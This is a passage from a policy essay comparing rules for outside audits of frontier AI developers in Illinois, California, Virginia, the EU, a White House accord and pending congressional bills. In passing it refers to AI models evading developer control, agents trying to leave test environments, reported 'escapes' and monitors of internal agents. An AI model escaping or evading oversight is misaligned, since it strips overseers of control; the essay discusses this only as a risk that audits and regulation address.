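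From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The first audit is due from the same date, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. From 1 January 2027, large developers must also file a yearly statement with the state's emergency management agency that identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts.

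The framework deals only with catastrophic risk, which the Act defines too narrowly to include anything like the failures in Amsterdam's welfare office. A model must be able to contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

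The auditor checks whether the company has complied with this part of the Act, which includes following its own framework, and assesses its internal controls. The company sets the thresholds in that framework, so a developer that sets stricter limits is more likely to be found in breach, as under ISO/IEC 42001. A company can also loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Publication should discourage the most blatant changes, because outsiders can compare the two versions.

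### The auditor's access and independence

The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. The Act doesn't mention model weights or the right to run tests, so an auditor who wanted either would have to argue that it is reasonably necessary. The company may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These are sensible precautions against theft, but an AI auditor who can't take notes will find it hard to keep records that support their opinion, as accountants must.

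The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor doesn't need a licence, but must have demonstrated competence and experience in employing or contracting experts in frontier safety. The audit report must name the people involved and disclose any conflicts of interest.

These rules prevent obvious conflicts of interest, such as an auditor owning shares in the company, but not subtler ones. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) uses an invented case to test a different set of independence rules, written by the AI Evaluator Forum. In this case, a man gives his sister his shares in the AI company they founded and starts an evaluation organisation. While he is evaluating the company, she offers him a job at four times his salary, plus equity to replace what he gave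 up. He also worries that he will get no more invitations if his report is harsh.

Bak-Coleman argues that the forum's rules miss recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. The same criticism applies equally to the Illinois Act. The evaluator in Bak-Coleman's deliberately absurd example no longer owns shares, so he might well pass the Act's test of financial interest. He would probably have to disclose the job offer in the report, so readers could take it into account, but the Act doesn't clearly disqualify him. A waiting period before auditors can work for a company they have examined would solve much of this problem.

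### What the public sees, and what follows

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe each kind of redaction and justify it as far as those concerns allow. These rules are stricter than the terms METR accepted at Anthropic, though a company could probably call much of what Anthropic redacted a trade secret.

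Even the state's attorney general and emergency management agency receive the same redacted copy as the public, and the Act gives them access to the report on request "with redactions". It also exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public-records requests, so lawmakers evidently expected the state to obtain one sometimes, perhaps in a lawsuit. Officials who have only the redacted copy can't tell whether the company removed a trade secret or a description of a failure.

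A company can still release or use its model after a bad audit report. Breaking its own framework, skipping the audit or making a materially misleading statement about its risks can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit, their second-lowest level, costs $1 million or more, so a company that skipped its first audit would risk a fine no larger than the price of an audit at that level. Few companies are likely to skip audits openly, because a lawsuit would be embarrassing and later fines are higher, but the first fine adds little to that pressure.

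Illinois has avoided one of the main problems with New York City's hiring law, under which employers could decide that their tools were exempt and outsiders couldn't tell. Illinois uses numerical thresholds that few companies exceed, and the state will publish a list of developers that have filed their yearly statement, so a missing audit should be easy to notice. However, it is harder for outsiders to verify the total number of calculations a company used for training, and the law would not cover a developer that trained a very capable model while staying below the threshold for calculations.

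### California and Virginia begin with the auditors

Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but there is no agreed equivalent for frontier AI. California is trying to fill that gap with two laws, described in the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. SB 813 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to bring together working groups to develop standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, as private bodies that check AI developers are usually called in the United States. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.

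Each law needs the other, because the register would be little more than a list of names without standards, and an auditor could ignore the standards and keep finding clients if there were no register. Together, the laws could let the state remove bad auditors from the market, but officials would first need a way to find bad audits. Gujarat's regulator could also disqualify its pollution auditors, but they reported false readings until someone began to repeat their measurements.

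If California interprets "audit" broadly, the ban on unregistered audits could cover uncommissioned research such as *Gender Shades*, which would exclude some of the most independent auditors. It would be safer to apply the ban only to people who sell audits or whose reports a company uses to meet a legal duty.

The Transparency Coalition says the two laws regulate auditors but don't require AI companies to hire one. Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission on technology and science to study how the state could license AI auditors and to recommend a law, which legislators may consider in early 2027. The Transparency Coalition is an advocacy group that testified for the California bills and advised on the one in Illinois, so its optimism about all three states is to be expected.

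### Europe's two systems

The European Union regulates AI in hiring, credit and public benefits much more heavily than any American state does, but it usually doesn't require an outsider to check those systems. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, the maker assesses its own system, prepares the technical documents and declares that the system complies. An outside body is involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as many medical devices, that already needed outside approval. Public authorities can inspect a system later.

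The EU's duties for high-risk systems mostly require governance-by-design, with little independent assurance. A company selling the same CV-scoring program in both places will need an outside bias audit in New York, and logs, risk controls and human oversight in Paris. The European duties don't start until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

General-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, fall under separate rules. Developers of the most capable ones must evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and can show that they do so by following a voluntary code of practice. In addition to the company's own tests, the code calls for independent outside evaluators unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe with respect to the risk in question, or the company searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any.

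The second exception could matter a great deal because few organisations can examine a frontier model. The think tank interface argues that the EU and its member states should fund this capacity through grants and competitions, and consider creating or expanding government evaluators. More capacity would give companies less reason to rely on the exception.

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to restrict a model's sale and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, roughly a hundred times the largest penalty for a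 single violation in Illinois. Few other rules in the United States or the European Union let a public body both choose the evaluator and punish the company.

### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far preferred promises to duties. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

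1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from accessing other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these teams and auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

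This is a reasonable structure, and large banks have something similar. The fourth layer is useful because executives may not pass on unwelcome results if the auditor reports only to them. In listed American companies, a committee of independent directors also appoints the accountant who audits the books, a rule the accord could have copied but doesn't include.

The accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an independent auditor or give a standard for deciding that a control is "working". If a company's monitors catch 70 per cent of an agent's attempts to leave its test environment, one auditor might pass them and another might not, and both would comply with the accord. A company could satisfy the third layer with a months-long investigation by METR or with a brief document review by a firm that had never tested a model.

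Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a giant loophole. She runs Schellman, the firm that certified Anthropic and IBM under ISO/IEC 42001. She has an obvious interest in a stricter accord, which would presumably require the kind of accredited assurance her firm sells, but the gap is still evident.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no legal duty, and its text says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the arrangement. He told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Competitors have a reason to expose one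 another's failures, but they can't see inside one another's systems, and each may worry about starting a round of accusations. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. This may be the most useful part of the accord if the results are public and specific.

The accord can still have some effect, because a board that has promised an external audit will find it awkward to explain why there wasn't one, especially after the summer's escapes. But the public would need to know that the audit didn't take place, and the accord sends the auditors' reports to the board.

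### Bills in Congress

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the U.S. House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which has a part on "independent verification". According to Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026), the bill would require frontier developers to obtain audits from designated private verification organisations and would override state AI laws for three years. ML Strategies reported that opposition to the override had stalled the bill by August.

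Three newer proposals were before Congress in early December, and none of them would override stronger state laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much power the evaluations would carry:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
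- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so the company would have to wait for a decision.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

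The last of these would legally require embedded evaluators, which Anthropic now hosts voluntarily. None of the three is law. If Congress passes one that requires audits at least as strict as those in Illinois, the Illinois law lets the state's agency accept compliance with the federal rules instead, in which case a developer would need only one audit.

### The rules side by side

The California laws don't appear in this comparison because they regulate auditors, not audits of particular companies.

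| | Illinois SB 315 | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding? | Yes, audits from January 2028 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | The Act is, the code is voluntary | No |
| Criteria | The Act and the company's own framework | The Act, with technical standards still to come | The Act, and the company's own risk thresholds under the code | Whether the controls are "working" |
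| Assessor's access | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit, under the company's security rules | Full, because the maker usually assesses itself | The Commission can request access to the model and its source code | Not specified |
| Who picks the assessor? | The company | Usually no outside assessor | The company under the code, the Commission for its own evaluations | The company |
| Publication | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | No public audit report | Reports go to the EU's AI Office, with public summaries in some cases | Reports go to a board committee |
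| Consequence of a bad finding | Possible civil penalty of up to $1 million, later $3 million | The maker must fix the system before selling it | Fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, or limits on sale | The board committee should see that the company fixes the problem |

*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York's hiring law as an example of a rule that was too narrow to change much.

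Illinois law handles the risks of internal use fairly well. The frameworks it requires must cover models that a company uses only internally, where some of the worst incidents of 2026 began, and large developers must regularly send the state a summary of those risks, normally every three months. The law does badly at protecting people from biased decisions, because an audit of catastrophic risk does not help an applicant whom a biased model rejects. European law covers the decisions that affect most people, but it usually lets makers assess their own systems.

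If a law gave audited companies immunity from lawsuits, they would have a strong incentive to hire lenient auditors. The Illinois Act avoids this by stating that its duties don't limit any rights or remedies under other laws. The accord gives companies no immunity either, but it lets them advertise an "independent audit" that outsiders may never see.

### Private auditors or government evaluators

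The Transparency Coalition compares private AI auditors to the accounting firms that check company accounts. Private firms can pay enough to attract people who might otherwise work for a developer, and competing firms can try different methods. They also have reputations to protect. Arthur Andersen, which had approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, collapsed after Enron's fraud came to light.

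That example is less reassuring than it sounds, because investors had already lost their money by the time Andersen lost its clients. Concern for its reputation keeps an auditor strict only if someone would discover a bad audit and clients want strict ones, which Gujarat's polluting plants did not. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's arrangements for outside evaluation will produce meaningful oversight. The same question applies to any company that chooses its evaluator and sets the terms.

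A government evaluator does not depend for business on the companies it evaluates. It can test a model against classified information about weapons and, if the law allows it, demand access that a private firm would have to negotiate. The UK AI Security Institute had skilled testers but no power to demand access, so Anthropic could reportedly withhold Mythos 5.1 from it.

Governments have interests of their own, however. The Trump administration wants American companies to stay ahead, and on the day of the accord the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Government reviews can also be more secretive than private ones. An executive order of 2 June led to a voluntary federal framework for reviewing frontier models, but the administration kept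 the framework confidential, which left people unable to judge whether a model had passed a demanding test. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it.

The two kinds of assessor can be combined. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators, because companies now either test their own models or choose the vendor that does. This would adapt the part of the Gujarat experiment that is easiest to apply to AI. Illinois's Act already charges large developers a share of what the law costs to administer. Legislators could add the auditors' fees to that charge and have the state assign the auditors. A small government team could then repeat part of the auditors' work and handle tests that need classified information.

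Neither arrangement guarantees a useful result. An auditor with every document but no good test will still learn little about how a model behaves, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests.

### Whether to wait for better methods

Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. Some of the best objections to a mandate come from supporters of outside assessment. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that it "remains notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants, and that experts don't agree on which risks matter most. Groves and colleagues found AI assurance fragmented and largely ad hoc.

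If the law demands audits before anyone knows how to do them well, companies will buy whatever counts as an audit. Weak methods may then become the accepted standard, and firms that sell them will lobby to keep that standard. The public may also place too much trust in systems that pass. In the experiments with planted faults, skilled auditors missed serious problems even with far more access than Illinois law guarantees.

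The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also argues for flexibility, saying that the right mix of outside assessments depends on how close a model is to a dangerous level of ability, how people will use it and what expertise the developer has in-house. A single fixed test would suit some models badly, but this approach lets developers decide how much outside scrutiny they need, and a developer in a hurry has an incentive to choose little.

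The objection is strongest against laws that would have an auditor certify a model as safe. It is much weaker against the Illinois requirement, under which auditors mainly check whether a company did what it had promised. An auditor can find out whether a required test took place before release, whether someone signed off on the result, or whether the monitors covered every internal agent, all without a theory of machine deception. One person from METR found a gap of this kind at Anthropic in three weeks. Governments can make such checks compulsory now, as long as nobody presents the results as proof of safety.

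Waiting also slows the improvement of audit methods, because auditors develop better ones by examining real systems, and without a legal duty they can do so only where a company lets them in. Illinois has left itself until 2028, and California's working groups could use that time to write the standards that the Illinois law presupposes, beginning with the minimum access an auditor needs and the records a company must keep.
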